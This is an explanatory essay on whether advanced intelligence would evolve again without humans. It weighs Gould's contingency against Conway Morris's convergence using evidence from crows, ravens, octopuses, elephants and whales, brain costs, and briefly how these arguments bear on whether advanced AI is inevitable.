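# Whether advanced intelligence would arise without humans

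## What the question asks

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species to have built a civilisation with science and machines. People disagree about how much luck that took. Some think evolution tends to produce clever, social, tool-using animals, so another lineage would eventually have done roughly the same if our ancestors had died out. Others think human intelligence came from a run of accidents and nothing like it would appear again.

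A similar disagreement exists about artificial intelligence. Some people think any society with enough science would build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Others think such AI will exist only if particular people and institutions decide to make it. Biologists, palaeontologists and astronomers have mostly argued about animals, while philosophers and historians of technology have mostly argued about AI.

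### Three claims

Someone who says that advanced intelligence was "bound to happen" could be making a biological claim, that other lineages on Earth or elsewhere would evolve minds able to build a science-based civilisation. They could be making a technological claim, that a society with such minds would build advanced AI. Or they could be making a practical claim, that because all this is coming anyway, people alive now should act differently, perhaps by working on how the technology arrives instead of trying to prevent it.

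One of these claims can be true while another is false. Humans might be a fluke and still build advanced AI once they exist. The galaxy might hold many civilisations, most of which considered building advanced AI and decided not to. The practical claim also needs its own argument. Everyone dies, for example, but medicine is still worth having because it matters when and how people die.

The best-known argument from biology to AI comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. As Shulman and Bostrom describe it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Chalmers reasons that because evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. This argument concerns only what people can do. To conclude that they will do it, Shulman and Bostrom's fuller version adds the premise that if the job is not extremely difficult for engineers, someone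 will probably do it before too long. They are willing to grant this premise and focus on the others, but for anyone who doubts the technological claim, this premise most needs defending.

Their version also relies on the biological claim that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. If our ancestors became intelligent only through extraordinary luck, their success gives an engineer much less reason to expect the same result. But this claim is one of several supports for the argument. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone optimistic enough about programmers' ingenuity does not need evolution as evidence.

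### What counts as intelligence, and as evolving it separately

"Intelligence" has no standard definition, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Some researchers who search for signals from other planets count a species as intelligent if it builds radio telescopes. That test is sensible for an astronomer, but it excludes crows. Psychologists who compare animal minds usually mean something broader. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, which criticises their approach, lists flexible behaviour, self-control, insight, innovation and problem solving.

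"Advanced intelligence" can mean either general intelligence or technological intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to solve new problems across many domains, including ones the animal did not evolve to solve. Technological intelligence is general intelligence combined with enough language and cumulative culture (each generation building on what the last one learned) to build a science-based civilisation. An octopus may have a fair amount of general intelligence, but it has no language or cumulative culture. Evidence that general intelligence often evolves is therefore only partial evidence about technological intelligence.

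Much of the biological argument depends on convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Dolphins and the marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs both evolved streamlined bodies, though their common ancestor was a land animal without one. Species can also be alike because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor, as with the bones shared by a human hand and a bat's wing. A trait that ten thousand species inherited from one ancestor counts as evolving only once. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) draws on a survey finding that at least 49 animal lineages separately evolved organs that detect light, so these organs look much more like a repeatable result.

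Even so, the trials are never fully independent. Orgogozo cites pea aphids, gall midges and spider mites, which each gained the ability to make carotenoid pigments by picking up genes from fungi. They could all do this because they already had the molecules from which the pigments are made. Similarly, according to slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies risks from AI, octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from a flatworm-like ancestor, and their nervous systems share an ancient origin. The cleverness of these animals is therefore much weaker evidence about how often nervous systems appear than about what happens once they exist.

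### Replaying the history of life

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the debate its standard image: the history of life as a tape that is rewound to some chosen moment, erased from that point on, and run again. He thought the second run would look different from the first. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes, he called the chance that anything like human intelligence would reappear "vanishingly small".

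Gould's answer rests on contingency, the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He never formally defined the word, and his readers still disagree about how the replay should start. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty argues that it should start from identical conditions, so that only chance can change the outcome. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, think Gould more often meant a replay with a small change at the start. They treat the two versions as aspects of the same property, and the choice between them seems to matter little for the question of intelligence.

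The answer depends heavily on how far back a replay of evolution starts. Gould's estimate of "vanishingly small" applied to a replay from the early days of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed that preserves some of the earliest known complex animals. That estimate doesn't cover a replay that begins with apes.

Biologists have seen this dependence on the starting point in the laboratory. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and kept them in identical flasks. The broth contained glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Lenski's team froze living samples every 500 generations or so. At around 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat the citrate. The other eleven still had not after more than 65,000 generations.

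In *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017), Zachary Blount, who worked on the experiment, describes how he tested whether that population had just been lucky. He thawed its ancestors from many different dates and let each evolve again. He tested more than 40 trillion cells, and the ability reappeared 17 times, always in replays that began from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations, which had spread for unrelated reasons, had made the final change far more likely. So the question of whether these bacteria would evolve to eat citrate has no single answer, because the chance was tiny from the original ancestor and much higher from a late enough sample.

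For technological intelligence, too, the answer depends on where the replay starts. A replay from the origin of life begins with only single cells, so a great deal has to happen again. Mills and colleagues list the transitions that researchers most often propose as improbable: life itself, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each could happen only after the one before it. A replay from the first animals already has the oxygen and the complex cells. A replay from the great apes also has large brains, grasping hands and a complicated social life, and mainly lacks language and cumulative culture.

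The world just after human extinction would resemble the ape case, except that the particular apes whose descendants became human would be gone. Chimpanzees and gorillas would still be around if whatever killed the humans spared them, and so would crows, elephants and octopuses. Evolution would also have limited time, since models that Mills and colleagues cite put the end of the biosphere, or at least of most land plants, 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now.

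A collapse that left some people alive would raise a different question. The survivors would already have human brains and language, so intelligence would not need to evolve again. Whether they would rebuild science and industry is a question about history, resources and institutions.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the answers can be. The percentages below are made up to illustrate the method and are not estimates. Each is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

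| Starting point | Next step | Chance of that step (illustrative) | Chance of technological intelligence from here (illustrative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cells | Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 10% | 0.006% |
| Oxygen-producing bacteria | Complex cells | 2% | 0.06% |
| Complex cells | Animals | 20% | 3% |
| First animals | Animals much like great apes | 25% | 15% |
| Great apes | Language and cumulative culture | 60% | 60% |

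Each number in the last column is that step's chance multiplied by the chances of all the steps below it. From the first animals, the chance is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. From the first cells, it is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6, which is 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.

A person with these numbers can consistently think that technological intelligence is very unlikely to arise from bacteria and likely to arise from apes. Two people who disagree about whether intelligence was "inevitable" may have different starting points in mind. Estimating the chance of advanced AI adds one more factor, the chance that a civilisation builds it. If that is 90%, the chance of advanced AI is 54% starting from apes and still under 0.01% starting from the first cells. After a collapse, the biological steps are already complete. If the survivors have an 80% chance of rebuilding a science-based civilisation, the chance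 of advanced AI is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

The table is too simple in at least one important way, because it follows only one route to technological intelligence. Such intelligence might also arise in a lineage nothing like apes, and a full total would have to include the chance of every such route. So if the figures for the individual steps were right, the table's totals would be minimums.

The example also shows how the evidence can mislead. Suppose there are 100,000 planets with simple cells and the odds on each are those in the table. About six would produce civilisations, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. Only those six planets would have historians, who would all find that every step had succeeded on their own planet.

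This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produced observers can be observed from within. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a far more extreme case, in which human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> life-bearing planets. Every civilisation in that universe would still find that evolution had produced it. So we cannot conclude from our existence alone that intelligence wasn't very hard to evolve. How much we can infer from it depends on unsettled theories of how observers should reason about their own existence.

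### Inevitable when, and in what form?

"Inevitable" is too strong a word for most evolutionary outcomes. Blount and colleagues call natural selection deterministic because it systematically favours some variants over others, but they deny that its results are inevitable, since even a helpful mutation can vanish by chance while only a few individuals carry it.

For technology, a more useful notion is near-inevitability, a high probability that something eventually happens under almost any policy people could realistically choose. Suppose advanced AI has a 95% chance of arriving under current policies, but governments could realistically agree to a treaty that would stop it. Then its arrival is very likely but not near-inevitable.

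The answer also depends on how much time "eventually" allows. An event with a 1% chance of happening in any given thousand years has about a 0.1% chance of happening this century and over a 99.9% chance of happening within a million years. Similarly, Orgogozo suggests that the *E. coli* populations that never evolved the ability to eat citrate might do so with more time. But the event has to remain possible throughout that time, and a planet stays habitable for a limited period. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) therefore counts an evolutionary step as hard only relative to the time available for it.

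An argument can make AI look possible yet give almost no information about when it will arrive, so a claim that it will arrive soon needs separate evidence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Even a century of further growth at the usual pace would not have closed that gap without a much more efficient search. Their figures apply only to that method and do not rule out others.

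Whether advanced intelligence would arise is a separate question from what form it would take. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both feed on grubs in dead wood. Birds have no fingers and primates have no beaks, so the two evolved different tools for finding the grubs and digging them out. Similarly, Mills and colleagues think something like humans may have been a probable outcome on Earth, but they say they do not claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

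Machines may allow even more variety. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* takes up the writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that AI will produce "artificial aliens", minds with traits well outside anything that has evolved. Someone could believe that advanced AI of some kind is nearly inevitable and still think that its design, when it arrives and who controls it are open for people to decide.

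## The view that evolution would produce intelligence again

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, spent years studying the Burgess Shale fossils that Gould wrote about, and he came to the opposite conclusion. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), he calls the evolution of an animal very similar to *Homo sapiens*, though not exactly the same, "an inevitability".

### Few designs that work

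An animal could take an astronomical number of forms, but Conway Morris thinks only a minute fraction of them would work, so distantly related lineages keep arriving at the same ones. His standard example is the camera eye, in which a single lens focuses light onto a retina. According to the summary of his lecture *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* (2024), it evolved at least seven times, including once in a jellyfish. Humans and octopuses both have one. Their last common ancestor lived about 550 million years ago and may have looked like a slug, according to the University of Cambridge's account of his book *The Runes of Evolution*. It had at most a simple eyespot.

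Other biologists share much of this view. George McGhee, who wrote a book-length survey of convergent evolution, thinks convergence happens partly because the number of ecological niches is limited (Klimentidis 2012, *On the Limits of Diversity*). He predicts that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would have the streamlined shape of a porpoise or a shark.

The argument needs more than a long list of examples. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, identify three claims behind it: the same problems recur throughout the history of life, those problems have few good solutions, and lineages can reach the solutions despite the bodies they have inherited. Eyes fit all three claims well, because light is almost everywhere, optics is the same everywhere, and many different proteins can make a transparent lens.

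Gould would have most doubted the claim about reaching the solutions. Conway Morris answers that evolution is "lazy", meaning that it keeps putting old parts to new uses. Lens proteins first had other functions in microorganisms. Many of the steps towards a nervous system took place in single-celled creatures. Most animals turn outside stimuli into nerve signals with one family of receptor proteins, but insects smell with a protein of separate origin that has almost the same structure. If suitable parts are this easy to find, he argues, the loss of any one step would not stop the whole sequence. He applies this even to complex cells, which many biologists think arose through a single piece of luck, because simpler cells already had proteins of the kind that form a complex cell's internal skeleton.

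Conway Morris makes a similar argument about mass extinctions. Mammals are usually said to owe their success to the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, but he thinks it only brought the arrival of a toolmaking species forward by about 50 million years. Mammals were already diversifying when it hit, and the ancestors of primates had already appeared. If it had missed, he argues, warm-blooded mammals would still have gained an advantage over reptiles in the temperate zones as the planet later cooled, and sooner or later some primate or its equivalent would have started making tools. Nobody can test this scenario, and it starts quite late in evolution, with early primates or something close to them already present.

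Conway Morris extends the argument to minds. The University of Cambridge quotes him as saying that intelligent life will emerge in any habitable zone that "doesn't boil or freeze", because "intelligence is convergent". He is a Christian and sees a deeply ordered world in this, but people can assess the biological argument without sharing his faith. Whether it holds for minds as well as eyes depends on what other animals can do and how independently they evolved those abilities.

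### Crows, ravens and parrots

An animal's cleverness is better evidence that evolution would produce intelligence again if the ancestor it shares with us had few of the brain features that make the animal clever. The dates below are approximate, and biologists reconstruct the ancestors' brains mainly by comparing living animals.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | Nervous system of that ancestor |
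| --- | --- | --- |
| Whales and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | Small mammalian brain that already had a layered cortex |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Much the same |
| Crows, ravens and parrots | About 320 million years ago | Small vertebrate brain with a pallium (the upper forebrain) but no six-layered cortex |
| Octopuses | At least 550 million years ago | Nerve cells and perhaps a very simple brain |

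New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild. They trim twigs into hooks and cut probes from the barbed edges of pandanus leaves, then use them to get insects out of holes. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube and gave a captive crow named Betty a straight piece of wire. She bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up in nine of ten valid trials.

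Betty may have been applying an existing habit to a new material rather than inventing on the spot, because Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows also bend the flexible twigs they use as tools. Habit is a weaker explanation for a 2018 experiment in which Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight crows a box of food and some pieces that were each too short to reach the food. Four of the crows fitted pieces together into a longer tool without being shown how, and one made tools out of three and four pieces.

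Ravens don't normally use tools in the wild, so they are useful for testing whether planning can extend beyond an animal's natural habits. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught captive ravens to open a puzzle box by dropping a particular stone into it. They then showed the ravens the box without the stone and took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the birds a tray that held the stone and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after that. The ravens picked the stone about 80% of the time and usually used it to open the box. They also did well after waits of up to 17 hours, and when they had to save a token to trade for food later.

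The ravens' choices may not show that they were imagining the future. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the birds had already earned food with the stone many times in training, so they may have come to value it more than the other objects. Johan Lind later showed that a computer model of ordinary reward learning, with no ability to picture the future, could produce similar scores. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* describes the same unresolved dispute about New Caledonian crows that select tools for later use.

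The evidence from birds' brains is less disputed. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has no layered cortex, and for a long time many scientists thought such a brain could support little more than instinct. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. They found about 1.2 billion in the raven's pallium and 1.9 billion in that of the blue-and-yellow macaw, a large parrot. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex, but its brain weighs four times as much as the macaw's. Birds can fit so many neurons in a small brain because the neurons are small and tightly packed.

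Neuron counts are only a rough guide to intelligence. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and one estimate for the long-finned pilot whale's cortex is 37 billion. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and only about 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

### Similar circuits built by different routes

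In mammals, most of the pallium becomes the neocortex, a sheet with six layers. Birds lack this sheet, and much of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, many in a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge. But the wiring is similar. In both groups, sensory signals arrive at one set of neurons, pass through others for further processing, and leave through an output set. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten proposed that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles and others later objected that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo.

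In one of three papers on this dispute published in *Science* in February 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues marked newly formed neurons in chicken, gecko and mouse embryos to work out when and where each part of the sensory circuit formed. They also measured which genes were active in individual cells. The corresponding parts formed at different times and in different brain regions in the three animals, and the excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, followed different genetic paths from early in development. If all three animals had inherited a finished circuit, they would probably build it in much the same way. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals had probably evolved this kind of sensory processing separately.

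Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues catalogued the cell types in the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Most of the inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, had close matches in the other animals. So did the excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged, though some in the chicken still resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found the same resemblance by a different method, comparing the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type.

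Zaremba's team also found convergence within a single brain. Two regions of the chicken pallium that start out in different parts of the embryo end up with similar patterns of gene activity, so similar adult neurons do not always have a similar origin.

Birds and mammals seem to have inherited many of the same kinds of cells and then evolved similar circuits from them in different ways. This is good evidence about a replay of evolution that starts 320 million years ago, with an animal that already had a pallium, but much weaker evidence about a replay from the first animals. The experiments were also limited to how chickens, geckos and mice process what they sense, and did not trace whatever circuits a raven uses to choose a tool.

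### Octopuses, elephants and whales

The octopus had to evolve much more to become intelligent after its lineage split from ours. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms, and its central brain forms a ring around its gullet. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one and let untrained octopuses watch. The watchers mostly attacked the same colour as the animal they had seen. Other researchers doubted that this was imitation, partly because octopuses live mostly alone and would seem to have little use for it. Julian Finn and colleagues filmed wild veined octopuses off Indonesia carrying halves of coconut shells across the seabed and later hiding inside them. Many biologists count this as tool use because the shells are an awkward burden until the octopus needs shelter.

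Elephants solve problems too, but they are much closer relatives of ours. Preston Foerder and colleagues hung fruit out of reach of three Asian elephants and left sticks and a large plastic cube nearby. One elephant, a seven-year-old named Kandula, ignored the cube for several sessions, then suddenly rolled it under the fruit and stood on it. Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of elephants a table that moved only if both animals pulled on the same rope. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive.

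Whales and dolphins provide some of the best evidence of animal culture. In Shark Bay, Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges on their snouts while they search the seabed for food, and daughters mostly learn this from their mothers. In 1980 observers off New England saw a humpback whale slap the water with its tail before feeding. Jenny Allen and colleagues examined 27 years of records and found that the habit had spread to 37% of the whales they could identify, mainly between animals that spent time together.

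Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds—For How Long*, calls whales and primates a striking case of convergence. They live in very different physical surroundings, and she thinks social demands mattered more than physical ones. That may be right, but whales, elephants and primates all inherited a layered cortex from the same small mammals. They are separate trials of whether a mammal's brain will grow large and flexible, but we can't use them to estimate how often evolution would produce a mammal's brain.

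### How to tell when a repeat counts

Flowers have evolved shapes that suit beetles more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times. These examples could not help us predict what would evolve on a planet without beetles or ants. Powell and Mariscal argue that people on Conway Morris's side have grouped examples like these with eyes, and that this makes their case look weaker than it is. They suggest judging each example by its specificity, its independence and its scope.

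Specificity is how much detail the lineages share. A camera eye has a lens and a retina, whereas "some way of avoiding predators" is so vague that Gould could agree it would evolve again. Scope is how common the necessary conditions are. Water and light are probably common on planets with life, but beetles probably aren't.

A similarity is more independent the less it depends on inherited ways of building a body. Stickleback fish in separate lakes have repeatedly lost the armour around their pelvis by switching off the same gene. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition", because selection keeps reusing a developmental system that could easily have been different. Gould's theory predicts repeats of this kind. Powell and Mariscal reserve the term "true convergence" for repeats that don't depend on such an accident, and these do count against his theory.

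Gould wrote mainly about bodies, but Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, in *Convergent minds*, take up the same question for minds.

By these tests, the octopus is the most independent of the animals above, followed by the birds, then the elephants and whales. Scope is harder to judge. The octopus has neither a long life nor a complicated society, so intelligence may not need them, though crows, elephants and dolphins have both. The evidence is weakest on specificity. Nearly everyone who studies these animals agrees that they behave flexibly, but "flexible behaviour" is a broad description, much closer to "some way of avoiding predators" than to "a camera eye". The animal evidence gives less support to a claim the more closely that claim describes human thought.

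### The objection from shared genes

Mice and flies have very different eyes, but both start building them with versions of a gene called *Pax-6*, which they inherited from a common ancestor. Gould took discoveries like this as a sign that eyes did not evolve entirely separately. The same problem arises with brains, since insects and vertebrates use related genes to lay out the regions of their nervous systems. *Introduction to 'Homology and convergence in nervous system evolution'* explains that biologists still disagree about whether today's brains come from one ancestral brain or evolved their similarities separately.

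Powell and Mariscal reply that a shared gene undermines independence only if it explains the feature the animals share. *Pax-6* starts eye development, but it does not determine whether the eye is a camera eye or a compound eye, or what shape its lens takes. The common ancestor had the gene and probably had light-sensitive cells, but most of the evidence suggests that it had no complex eye. Its descendants therefore had to evolve the complex parts independently.

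Powell and Mariscal accept that this doesn't fully answer the objection. Light-sensitive cells may have evolved only once. That doesn't prove they were a fluke, but it means nobody knows how likely they would be to evolve in a replay. Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes are a robust outcome for animals that already have light-sensitive cells. The same reply seems to work for minds. Octopuses and crows may have inherited nerve cells and some of the genes that organise them, but no one thinks they inherited a brain that could solve puzzles.

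Shared traits can also mislead when two distant species have an ability that their closer relatives lack. Either both species gained it, or their common ancestor had it and the relatives lost it. Cartmill (2017), in *Convergent? Minds?*, points out that biologists have to map a trait across the whole family tree to tell these apart. The mapping may show that a species with a simpler mind lost an ability its ancestors had.

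Most animal lineages never became especially clever. Sheryl Coombs and Michael Trestman, in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, compared 35 traits in 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, the group that includes octopuses and squid, and the group that includes insects and spiders. They link this to good eyes and fast, well-controlled movement, which all three lineages evolved. Intelligence could still be inevitable despite this low proportion, because a replay of evolution would need only one or two lineages to become clever and would have many in which this could happen.

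### What the animals reach

Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, call behaviour flexible when an animal can keep changing the rules it follows throughout its life in response to experience. A crow that puts together a new kind of tool is flexible in this sense, but a male fruit fly that starts the same courtship routine whenever he smells a receptive female is not. Mikhalevich et al. accept that simple mechanisms can often produce flexible behaviour, and that experiments often can't distinguish those mechanisms from planning or reasoning.

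Some researchers suggest using evolution to help decide whether an animal has a certain ability. If distant lineages that face similar challenges have repeatedly evolved the ability, that is some reason to expect it in another animal that faces the same challenges. This seems sensible, but it creates a problem for the argument that intelligence would evolve again. If a researcher credits ravens with planning partly because apes in similar circumstances can plan, the ravens can't then serve as independent evidence that planning evolves repeatedly.

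*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further and argues that there may be no single thing called intelligence for these animals to converge on. Researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never call apes wingless crows, which suggests they measure other species against a human list of abilities. An animal's thinking may also be inseparable from its senses and the way it moves. If so, an octopus and a crow that both get food out of a container may be doing quite different things. This would be a serious problem for the view that minds everywhere are alike, but it matters less for the more modest claim that evolution has repeatedly produced animals that can solve new problems, by whatever means.

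In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, Conway Morris says that animals have no grasp of why things happen, even though the summary of his lecture treats crows as a sign that sentience is inevitable. His example is an experiment in which crows dropped stones into tubes of water to raise floating food. When the experimenters connected two of the tubes beneath the floor, where the birds couldn't see, the crows could learn which tubes worked only by slow trial and error, while a child quickly works it out.

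Some of his claims are too strong. He says animals never teach, but adult meerkats bring their pups dead scorpions, then disabled ones, and finally live ones as the pups get better at handling them. Still, his general view that a gulf separates humans from every other animal weakens his own argument. If he is right, crows and dolphins can't show that evolution tends to cross that gulf, and humans are the only species known to have crossed it. He calls the gulf a paradox and says the usual explanations for it, such as larger brains or a lucky mutation, are circular.

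The clearest gap is in technology. Many animals learn from each other, but their traditions rarely accumulate improvements. The best candidate for an exception may be the tools that New Caledonian crows cut from pandanus leaves. Gavin Hunt and Russell Gray studied the outlines that more than 5,000 of these tools had left in leaves at 21 sites, and found three designs. They proposed that the more complicated designs had developed from a simpler one as crows passed on small improvements. Nobody has watched this happen, and even if Hunt and Gray are right, the crows have only gone from a plain strip of leaf to a strip with a few steps cut into it.

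Octopuses have even less chance to build on what others have learned. Most live for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so each octopus has to learn for itself. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, similarly expects other planets with complex life to have creatures that learn, use tools and predict what their companions will do, but don't have minds like ours.

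## The view that human-level intelligence was an accident

Gould thought human intelligence was an accident, a view someone can hold while accepting that crows make tools and octopuses solve puzzles. PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?* quotes a 1998 essay in which he pointed out that minds with language and abstract thought have evolved only once, among the primates. There are about 200 species of primate and more than half a million species of beetle. Gould thought such minds would have evolved more often if they were a likely result of evolution.

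*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) reprints parts of a 1995 debate between the astronomer Carl Sagan and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who counted the groups of organisms that had evolved intelligence. Mayr noted that bacteria, fungi and plants never did. Of the 28 or more main groups of animals, he credited only the one that includes vertebrates with intelligence, though he also counted octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful case. Within the vertebrates' group, he found high intelligence only in one small part of the primates. His count is right for technological intelligence, but it seems too low for general intelligence, given what parrots and dolphins can do.

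Jerry Coyne, another evolutionary biologist, argued on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, that human intelligence is like the elephant's trunk. Both evolved once, and nobody thinks trunks were inevitable. He also denied that evolution eventually fills every niche, or way of making a living. Snakes have been around for 125 million years, and none has evolved to eat grass. One of his readers objected that grass-eaters need a bulky gut, which would not fit easily into a snake. That seems right, but it supports Coyne's point, because it means a niche can stay empty when no animal nearby has a suitable body.

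Sagan's best reply to Mayr was that there may be many routes to a species that can build radio telescopes, and their total probability could be substantial even if each is unlikely. Lineweaver objects that Sagan invented a category with only one known member and assumed that aliens would belong to it. But a category with one member can gain more. Insects were the only animals with powered flight until pterosaurs evolved it, followed by birds and bats.

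Richard Dawkins, who accepts much of the case for convergence, concluded in a comment under Coyne's post that language was not inevitable on this planet, but not very unlikely either. He reached this view by comparing how often different traits have evolved. Eyes have evolved dozens of times, flight and echolocation four times each, and language with complex grammar once.

### Whether brains tend to grow

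Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, thought fossils showed that brains had grown steadily in all kinds of animals. The main evidence came from Harry Jerison, who measured fossil skulls and compared each animal's brain with the size expected for its body. On this scale the average living mammal scores 1.

Lineweaver points out that Jerison's graph follows the ancestors of the animal with the largest relative brain, so it was bound to rise. A graph of relative nose length among the ancestors of elephants would rise too, and no one would call long noses a goal of evolution. He says most lineages kept about the same relative brain size after splitting from ours. The exceptions on the graph are birds, dolphins, and the group that includes hoofed animals and carnivores, and he attributes these to genes and body plans they share with us.

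This picture seems to leave out a long-term rise in brain size. *Children of time* (Mussini 2023) cites studies that found long-term increases in relative brain size in birds, in mammals and in vertebrates as a whole. On a measure of relative brain size, the common ancestor of whales and hippos scored about 0.5, and some dolphins now score between 4 and 5. But these increases do not show that selection generally favours larger brains. The first animals had hardly any brain, so there was little room for brains to shrink, and even random change would have produced some larger ones as lineages multiplied. Gould made this argument in his 1996 book *Full House*.

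### What a large brain costs

Mayr told an interviewer in 2000, "It doesn't pay to be smart." An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its resting energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain of a child aged about five uses two-thirds of the body's resting energy, and that the body grows most slowly at around the same age.

Biologists have seen similar drawbacks in breeding experiments. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9%. The large-brained females did better on a test of telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies that learned faster than ordinary ones and found that the fast learners'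 larvae competed less well when food was scarce.

Learning also takes time and involves mistakes. Dornhaus compares bumble bees, which can learn to feed from almost any flower, with desert bees that visit a single species of cactus. The desert bee recognises its flower from birth and wastes no time on others, but the bumble bee does better when the flowers change. Learning helps only when the best behaviour varies over the generations, but not too fast, and an animal can work out what that behaviour is from reliable cues.

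These drawbacks explain why most animals have small brains, but they don't rule out benefits from large ones. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild. It is harder to explain why human brains grew so far beyond what other animals seem to need. Dornhaus suspects that sexual selection was responsible, and that clever people may have attracted more mates, as peacocks with showy tails do. If so, human intelligence may be as much of a fluke as the peacock's tail. This is speculative, and the comparison is imperfect because women and men both have large brains, while peahens lack the showy tail.

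### Whether intelligence helps a species last

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence is an advantage in the long run. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list large brains among the traits that helped them survive. Humans have built nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer a catastrophic pandemic. Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that uses it.

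The comparison of ages is unfair because it sets a whole lineage of horseshoe crab species, most of them extinct, against a single species, *Homo sapiens*. Primates as a group go back about 66 million years. Klotz also acknowledges a bias in seeing only the simple lineages that happened to survive. The mass extinctions are a poor test too, since no species with anything like human intelligence was alive during any of them. Other species may also have endangered themselves. Dornhaus notes that selection can favour traits that help individuals but ruin the species, as may have happened with sabre-toothed cats.

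The paper's best evidence is a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with relatively large brains are more likely to be endangered. These mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and produce smaller litters, so their numbers recover slowly. But this is their risk of extinction in a world where people are now the main threat to most large mammals.

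Even if Klotz is right, that would not show that intelligence is unlikely to evolve. A trait spreads when it helps individuals reproduce, even if it harms their descendants a million years later. Technological species might appear often and die out quickly. Klotz mainly argues that a machine with general intelligence would carry the same danger even if it shared human values. That is true only if the danger comes from general intelligence itself and not from something particular to humans, which is hard to establish from a single species that has not gone extinct.

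### What came together in the human line

Anthropologists disagree about why a brain that uses so much energy benefited our ancestors, but most of their explanations combine several traits. Primates had grasping hands because they climbed trees. More than 3 million years ago our ancestors were walking upright, which freed their hands to carry and make things, though their brains were still not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Our ancestors also lived in groups, so one animal's discovery could spread to others.

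Long lives mattered because human childhood is slow. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers eat more food than they produce until their late teens. Adults make up the difference over the following decades, often with help from grandmothers. A species whose adults usually died at 25 could not sustain such a slow childhood.

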